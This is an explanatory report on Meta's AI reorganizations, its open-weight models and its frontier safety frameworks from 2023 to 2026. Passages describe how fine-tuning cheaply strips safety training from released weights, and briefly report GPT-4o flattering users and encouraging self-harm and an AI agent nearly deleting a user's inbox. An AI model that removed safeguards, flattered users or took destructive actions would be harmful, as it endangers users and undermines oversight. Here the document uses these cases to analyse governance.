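# Meta's AI reorganizations and its frontier safety policy, 2023–2026

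## Meta's AI teams, open-weight models and safety frameworks

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is a large developer of AI models. It reorganized its AI work several times between 2023 and 2026, most visibly by creating Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. It first published a safety policy for its most capable models in February 2025 and rewrote it in April 2026.

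### Meta's AI organization in early 2023

At the start of 2023 Meta had no single AI division, because it had broken one up the previous June. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, explained in a post for Meta (2022) that the central organization had struggled to build its work deeply enough into the products, so the product groups would now own their AI systems. The teams behind recommendations, advertising and content protection joined product engineering. FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), the company's long-standing research laboratory, joined Reality Labs Research, in Meta's virtual and augmented reality division. The Responsible AI team moved into a group named Social Impact. Axios reported in *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022) that Jerome Pesenti, who had led the central organization for four years, left the company after helping to design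 its replacement.

FAIR and the product teams wanted different things from AI. Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR and was Meta's chief AI scientist, led the laboratory with Joelle Pineau and Antoine Bordes under a charter of basic research and open science. According to Fortune (2024), the product teams wanted narrow tools that could tag friends in photos, recommend posts or catch fake accounts. Some Meta executives were dismissive of OpenAI and DeepMind for pursuing artificial general intelligence, and LeCun thought it was a long way off. People with that outlook had little reason to rush to publish a policy on catastrophic risks from AI, though no other developer had published one by then either.

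On 24 February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). The *LLaMA* paper reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks. Three days after the release, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced a new product group for generative AI. Axios reported in *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023) that Ahmad Al-Dahle would lead the group and report to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, while longer-term research would stay outside it. The group drew dozens of employees from teams across the company, according to the South China Morning Post's *Meta to form AI product team to keep up with chatbot competition*.

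In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta said it would initially release the model under a noncommercial license and grant researchers access case by case, to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". The model leaked within days. CyberScoop reported that someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan and that copies spread through file-sharing networks. In June two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak, in a letter that Senator Josh Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). They complained that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk beforehand, and asked whether it had any guidelines for when a model should not be available to the public. Meta published its first safety framework twenty months later.

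### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A model's weights are its learned parameters, and a person who has them can run the model on their own hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download. "Open source" is a stricter term because it normally also covers things like training data and code, which most developers of "open" models don't release.

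A company that keeps a model's weights private serves the model through its own interface, so it can monitor for abuse, filter requests and answers, ban accounts and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have withdrawn its own copy and asked others to do the same, but it could not have removed the copies on other people's machines.

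A developer that releases a model's weights loses control over its safeguards as well as the ability to recall it. Chat models refuse requests such as writing malware because their developers trained them to, and anyone with the weights can reverse that with more training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several demonstrations, including one in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing. Developers have tried to build safeguards that resist retraining, but an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes experiments that reversed such safeguards with fewer than 100 training examples. Users who run the weights themselves can also leave out the separate filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs.

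Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can strip a large model's safeguards once and upload the result, which ordinary users can then download and run without knowing how to retrain a model. The original developer would have no direct view of what those users did with it.

Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data is a more promising defense, because a tamperer can't recover knowledge the model never learned. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering sharply reduced what models knew about biological threats. They also cite a test on gpt-oss in which it did not work, and they leave open whether filtering can ever separate skills as closely related as attacking and defending a computer network. For now, it looks like a useful partial measure.

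None of this shows that releasing weights is a mistake. Outside researchers can study an open model in ways they can't study a closed one, hospitals and governments can run it without sending data abroad, and smaller firms can build on it. The safety of a release depends on its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If equally capable weights are already in circulation, another set adds little risk. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and to act as capabilities grew. Tse and colleagues accept the marginal-risk test but warn, rightly it seems, that a series of releases, each only slightly riskier than the last, can add up to a large increase in risk without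 anyone having to justify the total.

For an open-weight developer, nearly everything depends on the decision to release. Tse and colleagues infer that capability thresholds should be lower for open models, because a capability that a company could safely offer behind its own interface may be too dangerous to publish as weights. They work at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organization, and at Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models, so their view does not come from hostility to openness. This matters for Meta because a company that moves from open to closed release acquires a reason to rewrite its thresholds, whoever runs its AI teams.

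### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted such a policy that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The core of a framework is a set of if-then commitments, each with a test, a threshold and a required measure.

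Suppose a company worries that its next model could let an amateur break into corporate networks. Before release, its staff plan to have the model attack twenty mock networks. They first write down that if it breaks into five or more without human help, nobody outside the company will get it. The model breaks into seven, so the company keeps the weights in house, works on safeguards and runs the test again.

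If the company planned to release the weights, its staff would also need to test a copy they had trained not to refuse requests, since someone will do the same after release. They would need to disregard any safeguard that works only while the company hosts the model.

Setting a threshold in advance matters because a company that has already built an expensive model has a strong incentive to loosen it. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues more mildly that decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc without predefined thresholds. Developers can define a threshold by the computing power used to build a model, by the estimated probability and size of a harm, or, as most have done, by what the model can do. Meta's 2025 framework instead starts from catastrophic outcomes and bases its thresholds on how much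 a model would help to bring them about.

Real thresholds are seldom as precise as five out of twenty. METR quotes one from Anthropic, a rival developer, that depended on whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction, and someone has to decide what counts as significant. A reorganization can therefore affect safety in two ways. New leaders can rewrite the policy, which outsiders can see, or interpret the same wording more loosely or more strictly, which is mostly hidden from them.

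In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's paper at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) reviews the literature and finds that the real-world effect of safety frameworks is largely untested and that it is unclear whether companies would keep to them under pressure. Zhang also cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary hearing in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but cannot establish that it is safe. This limitation is a bigger problem for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer that discovers a missed danger after releasing the weights has very few ways to respond.

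### The Seoul commitments

Meta wrote its first safety framework to fulfil a commitment it made at an international AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Meta published its framework on 3 February, and the opening section cites the commitments as the basis for the document's scope (Meta, 2025).

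The signatories also promised to assess the risks of their most capable models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how they arrived at them. They would develop or deploy a model further only if they judged that the remaining risk stayed below those thresholds, and "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy it at all. They agreed to tell the public how they were carrying out these commitments, except where doing so would reveal sensitive commercial information or increase risk.

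Two less noticed provisions are relevant to Meta's later conduct. Signatories promised to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work, so a company that reorganizes the people responsible for safety is changing something its promises cover. The commitments also allow that a company's approach "may evolve in the future", provided that it makes the change public and gives its reasons. Rewriting a framework is therefore not in itself a breach, but doing so without an explanation would be hard to reconcile with the text.

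The commitments are explicitly voluntary, with no inspector and no penalty. Compliance has been incomplete, as one would expect without enforcement. Four more companies joined after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty, and in December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with a published policy. By that count, at least eight signatories still had none about ten months after the original deadline. Meta met the deadline, and METR found that Meta's framework includes conditions for halting both the development and the deployment of a model.

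### The evidence and its limits

Much of the public information about Meta's reorganizations comes from internal memos that employees leaked and reporters excerpted. These memos can establish who reported to whom on a given date, but they are a partial source because executives write them for their staff rather than for the record, and reporters see only some of them.

Both versions of the safety policy are public and can be compared clause by clause, but they state intentions. Meta's commitment to stop developing a dangerous model does not show whether its managers have ever stopped one or come close. Readers have to look for that in Meta's own reports on its models, which cover risk tests, safeguards and the decision to release. Meta writes these assessments itself and decides what to include.

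Outside organizations have rated Meta's safety practices several times. These raters do not work for Meta, which is an advantage, but they rely mainly on what a company publishes. A company can therefore raise its score by writing a better policy without changing anything else, and it may get no credit for careful work it does in private.

The timing of the policy revision is weak evidence that it was linked to a reorganization, because Meta reorganized its AI work so often that a revision at almost any time would have come within a year or so of one. The timing would be stronger evidence if the revised policy contained changes that matched the known views of Meta's new AI leaders and that rival companies had not made, even though they faced the same laws and were building similar models.

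## The end of the Responsible AI team, 2022–2023

Meta broke up two similarly named teams within fourteen months. In September 2022 it disbanded the Responsible Innovation team, which advised designers on the social effects of new products. In November 2023 it dispersed the Responsible AI team, which built tools for testing machine-learning models.

### The Responsible Innovation team

Margaret Stewart, a vice president with a background in design, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018. Her *Breadth & depth* (2021) compares the team to a general practitioner who looks at the whole patient and refers difficult problems to specialists. Its members came from fields such as anthropology, civil rights and ethics. Product teams consulted them early in a design, through office hours or a longer "foresight workshop", and together they worked out who might misuse the product or be harmed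 by it. Early in the pandemic, for example, the team asked designers of COVID-19 features, in written guidance, to consider whether profiteers could exploit those features. Other teams reviewed products for privacy and safety before launch, so Responsible Innovation seems to have worked mainly by persuasion.

Zvika Krieger, who had led the Responsible Innovation team, told the Wall Street Journal that it contributed to the decision not to let users of Facebook's dating service filter people by race, Sinclair reported in *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*. Krieger also said the team had particular support from Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, who announced in 2021 that he was leaving.

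Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, linked the end of the Responsible Innovation team to Meta's finances. The company had just reported its first fall in revenue since it went public, its shares had lost more than half their value that year, and Zuckerberg had told investors and staff to expect smaller teams. The team had around two dozen people. Meta said it would reassign most of them but did not guarantee everyone a job. Six months later, Meta told Fortune that most were still at the company and worked directly with product teams, according to Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*.

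Sinclair reports that Meta's stated reason was that teams dedicated to specific issues worked better than one team covering many. By that reasoning, Meta should have kept the Responsible AI team, because it was a specialist team.

### What the Responsible AI team worked on

The Responsible AI team grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, when the public learned that a political consultancy had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from Facebook. Schroepfer asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had created some of the company's first ad-targeting algorithms, to examine how its algorithms affected society. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, Hao's 2021 investigation for MIT Technology Review, reports that the group started in April 2018 with five people as the Society and AI Lab. In 2020 it merged with a data privacy team and became Responsible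 AI.

One of the team's early ideas was to detect comments that expressed extreme views and hide them by default. According to Hao, the team struggled to get money for work that did not help Facebook grow. In September 2018, when Republican politicians were accusing Facebook of suppressing conservatives, Zuckerberg called Quiñonero Candela in to discuss bias in content moderation. Bias became the team's top priority, and its budget and staff grew. Hao concluded that executives favored this work because it might help Facebook avoid regulation, whereas work on misinformation and polarization would have reduced user engagement. Facebook disputed that and said it had built the team because it was the right thing to do.

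The team's best-known product was Fairness Flow, a tool for measuring how accurate a model is for different groups of users. An engineer could use it to check, for instance, whether a speech-recognition model understood some accents worse than others. The tool came with four definitions of fairness, since an engineer might want equal accuracy for every accent or only a minimum level for each.

In June 2021 Facebook, as Meta was then called, grouped its responsible AI work under privacy, fairness, robustness, transparency and accountability (Facebook, 2021). It had recently released Casual Conversations, a set of more than 45,000 videos that researchers could use to test whether vision and audio models worked equally well across ages, genders and skin tones. The Responsible AI team was helping to develop model cards (short standard documents that describe a model) and had begun designing an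 assessment of AI's effects that it hoped to add to the company's pre-launch checks. The robustness heading also included the word "safety", which in that context meant that a system should behave as intended under attack. A group of in-house testers tried to fool the models that Facebook used to find harmful content.

The account that Meta published in January 2023, ten months before the dispersal, covers much the same topics (Meta, 2023). Esteban Arcaute, the director of Responsible AI, was one of its four authors. Its most concrete safeguard is a system for housing advertisements, which Meta built as part of a settlement with the US Department of Justice. The system compares the people who see an advertisement with those eligible to see it, by age, gender and estimated ethnicity, and adjusts delivery when the two groups differ too much. The account mentions large language models mainly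 because Meta had published model cards for two of them. It does not discuss weapons, large-scale hacking or loss of control.

### How much authority the team had

Members of the original group hoped it would become a central office that evaluated AI projects and stopped those that broke its guidelines. It had nothing close to that power when Hao was reporting. The teams behind the news feed and advertising did not have to test their models for fairness, and the company still tied pay to engagement and growth. In its June 2021 post, Facebook said it aimed to eventually set fairness goals for every product team, which suggests that most teams did not yet have them.

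Hao's account of a dispute over misinformation shows what this meant in practice. If 10 percent of one political group's posts are false and 5 percent of another's are, a detector that is equally accurate for both will flag about twice as many posts from the first group. The Responsible AI team's guidance treated that result as fair. Members of the policy team under Joel Kaplan, then Facebook's vice president of global policy, took fairness to mean that a detector should not affect conservatives more than liberals. A former researcher told Hao that policy staff once blocked a detector of medical misinformation on those grounds. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied any such pattern. The incidents Hao describes show that another department could hold up a model, while Responsible AI could only publish guidance that others were free to ignore. They don't show policy staff overruling the team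 case by case, because many of the incidents came before Fairness Flow was in use.

The team then lost its sponsors and some of its staff. Quiñonero Candela left in 2021, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, and Schroepfer announced his departure the same year. In its June 2022 reorganization, Meta moved the team into the Social Impact group. By March 2023, Meta was describing the team's staff as more closely integrated with product design groups, though Arcaute told Fortune that responsible AI was still a priority.

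TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* reports that the team also had layoffs earlier in 2023. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* cites a Business Insider report that a restructuring that year had left "a shell of a team", and that the team had little autonomy and too much bureaucracy. Meta had been shrinking and moving the team for more than a year before it announced the team's end in November.

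### The dispersal in November 2023

On 18 November 2023, the technology news outlet The Information reported, citing an internal post, that Meta was breaking up the Responsible AI team. Reuters repeated the report before Meta had commented. Meta confirmed the move in an emailed statement the same day, as Kaur reported in *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups* (2023).

Most of the members went to the generative AI product team that Zuckerberg had announced in February. Its job was to train models for use in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to *Where Is Meta's Generative Play?*. During 2023 Meta announced chatbots for Messenger and WhatsApp and a photo editor for Instagram, and in October it began giving advertisers tools that generate image backgrounds and alternative wording. The remaining members of Responsible AI went to the AI infrastructure division,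 which builds the systems and tools Meta uses to develop and run its AI products, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023).

Meta said it wanted to bring the staff closer to the development of core products and technologies. It said those who joined generative AI would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts on responsible AI development and use", and that the changes would let the company "better scale to meet our future needs". The statement, as Kaur quotes it, does not name anyone in charge of the cross-company efforts.

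### Whether safety staff work better inside product teams

There is a good case for Meta's explanation. Ethics staff can change what a model learns if they work with the engineers while they choose training data, but if they first see the model when it is finished, they can usually only ask for a delay. Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that there was "definitely some logic" to moving ethics staff closer to engineers, because each side would better understand the other's goals and constraints. Meta's history also supports the argument, since the Responsible AI team had been separate for years and product teams had been free not to use its tools.

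Critics worried about the specialists' independence. A specialist who reports to the manager responsible for launching a product has a reason not to delay it, and has no department head to take an objection further. Kompella advises clients to involve ethics staff in development but also to keep a separate layer of governance for risk, legal and compliance oversight. ITPro accepted that embedded staff might offer alternative voices during development, but concluded that the team had been "more or less" gutted.

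Schroepfer had given Hao one of the better arguments for a central team. He said that an important, poorly defined area needs a dedicated team under the right leader. As the area matures, he said, product teams take on more of the work, but the company still needs the central team to keep up with the latest research. Generative AI was new to Meta's products and changing quickly in late 2023, so by this argument it was an odd time to give up the central team. A central team can also write down a standard, as Responsible AI did on misinformation, and outsiders can then hold the rest of the company to it.

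On balance, the critics seem right about the structure. Whether products became less safe as a result depends on what the former members went on to do. Meta's statement gives their destinations only as a group and does not establish what work their new managers gave them or whether anyone listened to them. Crediting them with safety work on a later model such as Llama 3 would require their names among its contributors or their own accounts of the work. Other people at Meta did related research. In an undated post, Meta describes a cross-disciplinary team at FAIR that works on socially responsible AI, including invisible watermarks for generated images, but the post does not connect that team with the staff who moved in November.

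Meta may also have had motives that had little to do with where safety staff work best. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University suggested to TechTarget that the team might not have contributed enough to revenue, or that the company expected to need legal compliance more than advice from in-house ethicists, with a US executive order just issued and the EU's AI Act under negotiation. Nikhil Lai, an analyst at Forrester, pointed to Meta's cost-cutting drive, the "year of efficiency". These are guesses by outsiders, but cost-cutting fits what other companies were doing. According to Bove, Twitter cut its ethical AI team in November 2022, and Microsoft laid off or reassigned its whole ethics and society team early in 2023. Microsoft said, much as Meta later did, that it wanted to integrate responsible AI staff with its product and design teams.

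### What the dispersal shows about safety policy

The dispersal is weak evidence about Meta's policy on catastrophic risk, because the Responsible AI team worked mainly on the social harms of products already in use. Meta had no policy on catastrophic risk to weaken in November 2023, and published its first, the 2025 framework, almost fifteen months later. The dispersal also did not break Meta's promise in Seoul to assign people and resources to managing severe risks, because Meta made that promise six months after the dispersal.

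Losing the team may still have hurt Meta indirectly. The team was designing an assessment of AI's effects to use before product launches, and people with that experience could have helped Meta, which was about to write its first safety framework. But testing whether a recommendation system treats users fairly has little in common with testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and Meta would have needed different specialists for the latter.

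The dispersal also can't be attributed to the leaders of Meta Superintelligence Labs, because it happened before their time. Alexandr Wang became Meta's Chief AI Officer in June 2025, nineteen months later. Under Zuckerberg and earlier executives, Meta had already established the practice of moving responsibility for AI's harms from central teams to product groups. If Meta later gave safety staff less independence, Wang may have continued that practice rather than started it.

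## The creation of Meta Superintelligence Labs and who decides on safety

Meta reorganized its AI teams three times between May and August 2025, leaving nearly all of them under one new executive, Alexandr Wang. Several of the people who now test Meta's models for catastrophic risks came from Scale AI, which Wang founded.

### Llama 4 and the May 2025 split

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 to a poor reception. Critics accused the company of training on test questions, which would have inflated the models' scores. An executive who has since left replied that this was "simply not true", according to Fortune (2026). Meta had previewed a larger version, Llama 4 Behemoth, which it described as one of the smartest language models in the world. *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that Behemoth had not been released by mid-June.

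Infobae's *Quién es Alexandr Wang, el joven prodigio de IA en Meta* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that this disappointment led Zuckerberg to restructure the team and change its leaders. Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026) retells the account that Zuckerberg and Wang gave on a podcast. In April 2025 Zuckerberg, unhappy with Llama, sent Wang a WhatsApp message asking to talk. The call lasted about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent him a memo saying that, in Zuckerberg's place, he would gather a small team of exceptional people and let them rebuild the work. Both men gave this account afterward and had an interest in defending the decision, but the date suggests that Zuckerberg was considering a bigger change before Meta announced a smaller one.

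The smaller change came in May, when Chris Cox, the chief product officer, told staff in a memo that he was dividing the AI work between two teams, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*. Connor Hayes would run AI products, including the Meta AI assistant. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had led generative AI since 2023, and Amir Frenkel would jointly lead AGI Foundations, which would build the Llama models. Both teams seem to have stayed in Cox's organization. FAIR remained separate, except for one multimedia team that moved to AGI Foundations. Its new director, Rob Fergus, had just returned from Google to replace Joelle Pineau.

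No one lost their job in the reorganization. Cox wrote that he wanted to give each group "more ownership", and Meta hoped smaller teams would develop products faster.

### The Scale AI investment and the memo of 30 June

Cox's structure lasted about a month. On 12 June Meta announced that it would invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49 percent stake and hire Scale's chief executive, Wang. Scale pays people to label and check data used to train AI systems, and its customers included OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Meta. A small group of Scale employees followed Wang to Meta. O'Brien reports that Wang kept his seat on Scale's board, even though the deal was meant to expand Scale's business with Meta.

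Wang was an unusual choice to run a research organization. Exame's *Novo CEO da Meta?* (2026), summarizing a Financial Times profile, reports that he had never worked directly on training a model. Zuckerberg bet that an outsider who had built a company would recruit and move faster than an established scientist.

Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) in a memo on 30 June. MSL combined "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams" with a new lab to develop the next generation of models, according to *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025). Wang became Chief AI Officer and head of MSL. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub and an investor in Scale, would help him lead it and run AI products and applied research. The memo also named 11 researchers whom Meta had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.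 In effect, Zuckerberg took Meta's largest models away from the chief product officer and put FAIR in the same organization as the product teams.

The passages that Axios and Goldman quote from the two memos don't mention safety, though the full memos may. Neither outlet reports a safety appointment alongside the others. Zuckerberg emphasized speed and rank, saying he was "fully committed to doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way".

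On 25 July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, a former OpenAI researcher, as MSL's chief scientist. Zhao had worked on ChatGPT and on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and Zuckerberg wrote that he had been the lab's lead scientist "from day one", according to Fortune (2025). In his own post, which came closer to the subject of safety, Zhao wrote that he looked forward to building superintelligence and "aligning it to empower people", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Meta announces its Superintelligence Labs chief scientist*. Aligning an AI system means making it pursue the goals that people intend.

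### The four groups of August 2025

On 19 August Wang divided MSL into four groups. He took charge of TBD Lab, which would build the largest models, while Fergus continued to lead FAIR (Built In, *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*). Friedman ran products and applied research, and a fourth group handled infrastructure. The other group leaders and Zhao reported to Wang (Goldman, 2025, *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'*).

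Wang now oversaw thousands of people, although the group at the core of model development had fewer than 200 members, according to Exame. In an email to staff, he argued that the new structure would let Meta "reach superintelligence with more velocity over the long term". Business Insider published the email, and Meta did not respond when Fortune asked it to confirm the contents.

None of the four groups had safety as its main job, so anyone working on it had to belong to a group with another purpose or report to Wang separately.

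### Wang's position in 2026

By March 2026, after job cuts at MSL and the departure of Yann LeCun, several news outlets were reporting that Wang had lost influence. Meta was creating an applied AI engineering organization under Maher Saba, a vice president at Reality Labs, with one team to build internal tools and another to supply data for the models. NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg 'Sidelining' Meta's Highest-Paid Executive* relays reports that engineers and researchers who had worked under Wang now answered to other executives. Wang had reportedly clashed with Cox and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, who wanted to draw on Facebook and Instagram data to make products people would use, while Wang wanted to focus on catching up with Google and OpenAI.

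The reports of Wang's decline now look exaggerated. Avocado, the code name for one of the projects he had reportedly lost, became Muse Spark, which MSL released in April 2026. Financial Express' *From Meta's $14.3 billion bet to clash with Mark Zuckerberg* credits Wang with overseeing its creation and launch. In August, Luke Metz, a prominent OpenAI researcher, joined MSL, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). After MSL released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, on 12 October, the Financial Times described Wang as a possible successor to Zuckerberg. Exame noted that Meta had announced no such change and that Wang still ran its AI work. In November, Meta expanded his organization further by buying Conductor, a startup whose app runs several AI coding agents at once, according to *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel* (Dina, 2026).

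However, Wang does not control everything his models need. In January 2026 Meta set up Meta Compute to plan how the company obtains and allocates computing capacity. Its leaders were Santosh Janardhan, the head of infrastructure; Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's vice chairman and president; and Daniel Gross, a vice president of product. On 11 November Janardhan told staff that he would leave in early 2027 and that Dave Brown, who came from Amazon Web Services, would take over infrastructure, according to News India Times' *Meta's Long-Time Head Of Infrastructure, Engineering Santosh Janardhan To Depart In 2027* (2026).

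### Who approved releases

Until April 2026, Meta's published safety policy did not identify the executives who could approve a model's release. According to its change log, Meta's 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* names two responsible posts for the first time, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

For Llama 4 and earlier models, Al-Dahle reported to Cox, who reported to Zuckerberg. One of them probably made the final decision on releases, but the reporting line does not prove who approved a particular model. After 30 June 2025, Wang managed the people who built the models, so a release would in practice have needed his support. The policy did not give him written authority over releases until nine months later. Under the 2026 framework, the Chief AI Officer approves deployment and supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, who carries out the risk assessments.

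Meta's official biography of Alexandr Wang describes him as the company's "first-ever Chief AI Officer". The post that gives him authority over releases therefore did not exist when Meta wrote its first framework.

### The safety staff inside MSL

Summer Yue, a vice president of research at Scale AI, moved to MSL in July 2025, soon after Zuckerberg's memo, to work on alignment and safety. The evidence for the date is weak. TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025) reported the move on 8 July but misspelled her name, and IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue* gives the same month but calls her a director. Meta's own reports confirm that she later worked there on safety. She had spent six years at Google DeepMind before joining Scale, where she led SEAL, a laboratory that evaluated models for safety.

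Another former head of SEAL, Zifan Wang, joined MSL in September 2025, according to The Org's *Zifan Wang*. Wang works on red teaming, in which staff attack a model to find its weaknesses, and previously worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. A third researcher, Felix Binder, trained in cognitive science and studies how to shape a model's values early in training, as he explains in *Felix Binder*, his profile page at MATS, an AI safety research program.

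Meta's old Responsible AI team mostly lacked specialists of this kind, so the reorganization seems to have added expertise here. It also gave Alexandr Wang safety staff who had worked for him before, which may help them get his attention but makes them look less independent.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, lists as its authors a safety team, the "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team", and an AI security team, with Yue as the contact. The report is more than 150 pages long, so the safety team had probably been at work for months.

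Its size is harder to establish because Meta credits the report to teams instead of individual authors. Job advertisements suggest that safety work was spread across several groups. In April 2026 Meta was hiring for a Safety System and Foundations team (Meta's *Research Engineer* (2026)), and in May it wanted a manager to build and run safety frameworks and coordinate risk assessments (Meta's *Program Manager, MSL Safety & Preparedness* (2026)). In an undated advertisement for a Safety Alignment team, Meta asks for experience in quickly fixing vulnerabilities in models (Meta's *AI Research Scientist Safety Alignment Team*). These advertisements show that Meta intended to hire, but not whether it filled the positions.

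In June 2026, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, who had founded the security startup Virtue AI, joined MSL with other members of their team, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Meta wanted them to strengthen the security of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

The 2026 framework introduces the most important safety post under Wang, the Director of Alignment and Risk, but does not name who holds it. Yue is the most likely first holder, since she was a director working on alignment and the only contact on the April report. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete* also describes a woman, MSL's "director of safety and alignment", who had to stop an AI agent from deleting her inbox. Her job title is similar to the one in the framework but not identical.

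Yue may no longer be Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), from 3 June, lists Nathaniel Li and Yue as contacts. Five weeks later, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) lists only Li, with no explanation. Li might have succeeded Yue, or might only have managed that report. A contact line is too little evidence to date an appointment, so the start and end dates of Yue's tenure are both reasonable guesses.

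### One executive for launches and safety

The best argument for giving Wang both jobs is that everyone knows whom to hold responsible. If Meta releases a dangerous model, its board, regulators and reporters can ask him why he approved it. He can also delay a launch or move engineers onto a safety problem, which the Responsible AI team never had the authority to do. A safety director who reports to him is one step away from the decision, and the framework requires him to give that director enough staff, money and computing power.

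Wang's success depends on shipping models. In late 2025, when he had little progress to report, Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, warned that failure would have very serious financial consequences, according to Infobae. That kind of pressure gives an executive a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably, and the person best placed to object works for Wang.

Meta says it manages risk through "Lines of Defense", a model familiar from banking in which the people who check a risk are normally independent of those who take it. The Director of Alignment and Risk lacks that independence. Some checks come from outside MSL, including a company-wide risk review before launches, a governance team that periodically examines how Meta manages risk, and board oversight. Meta is also developing a channel for employees to report breaches of the framework, but the reports will go to the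 Chief AI Officer as well as the governance team.

Zuckerberg's role weakens the argument from accountability too. Wang privately complained that Zuckerberg's hands-on management was too restrictive, according to Financial Express. A profile in Globes from autumn 2026, *המיליארדר ההיפסטר שמאחורי סוכן ה–AI המצליח של מטא*, describes Zuckerberg as still heavily involved in the AI lab's work. If Zuckerberg wanted a model released, Wang's approval might not show who had made the decision. Wang may also need the executives who run Meta Compute to keep his promise of computing power for safety tests.

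Naming a responsible executive is still better than naming nobody. The more serious weakness is that the safety director depends on Wang. Meta could reduce that dependence without slowing most launches by letting the director take a disagreement directly to the board.

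## Research cuts, automated risk review and the departure of senior scientists

On 22 October 2025 Alexandr Wang told staff at Meta Superintelligence Labs that he was cutting about 600 jobs there. The same week Meta cut more than 100 jobs among the staff who review its products for risk, and four weeks later Yann LeCun announced that he was leaving. Most of the risk reviewers worked on privacy and harmful content, and the disagreements LeCun later described were about who ran Meta's AI work and how to build advanced AI, so these events are weak evidence of a single retreat from safety.

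### The layoffs of October 2025

Wang cut about one in five jobs at MSL, which had nearly 3,000 employees according to Fox Business' *Meta cuts 600 jobs amid AI expansion push*. FAIR and the AI product and infrastructure teams all lost staff, according to Associated Press' *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025). Wang spared TBD Lab, which included many of the company's highly paid recent hires, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). Meta was still recruiting for its superintelligence work at the time.

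The people affected lost access to Meta's internal systems immediately and stayed on the payroll until 21 November, according to R&D World. Meta offered them 16 weeks of severance pay, plus two weeks for each year of service. It also encouraged them to apply for other jobs at the company, so fewer than 600 may have left.

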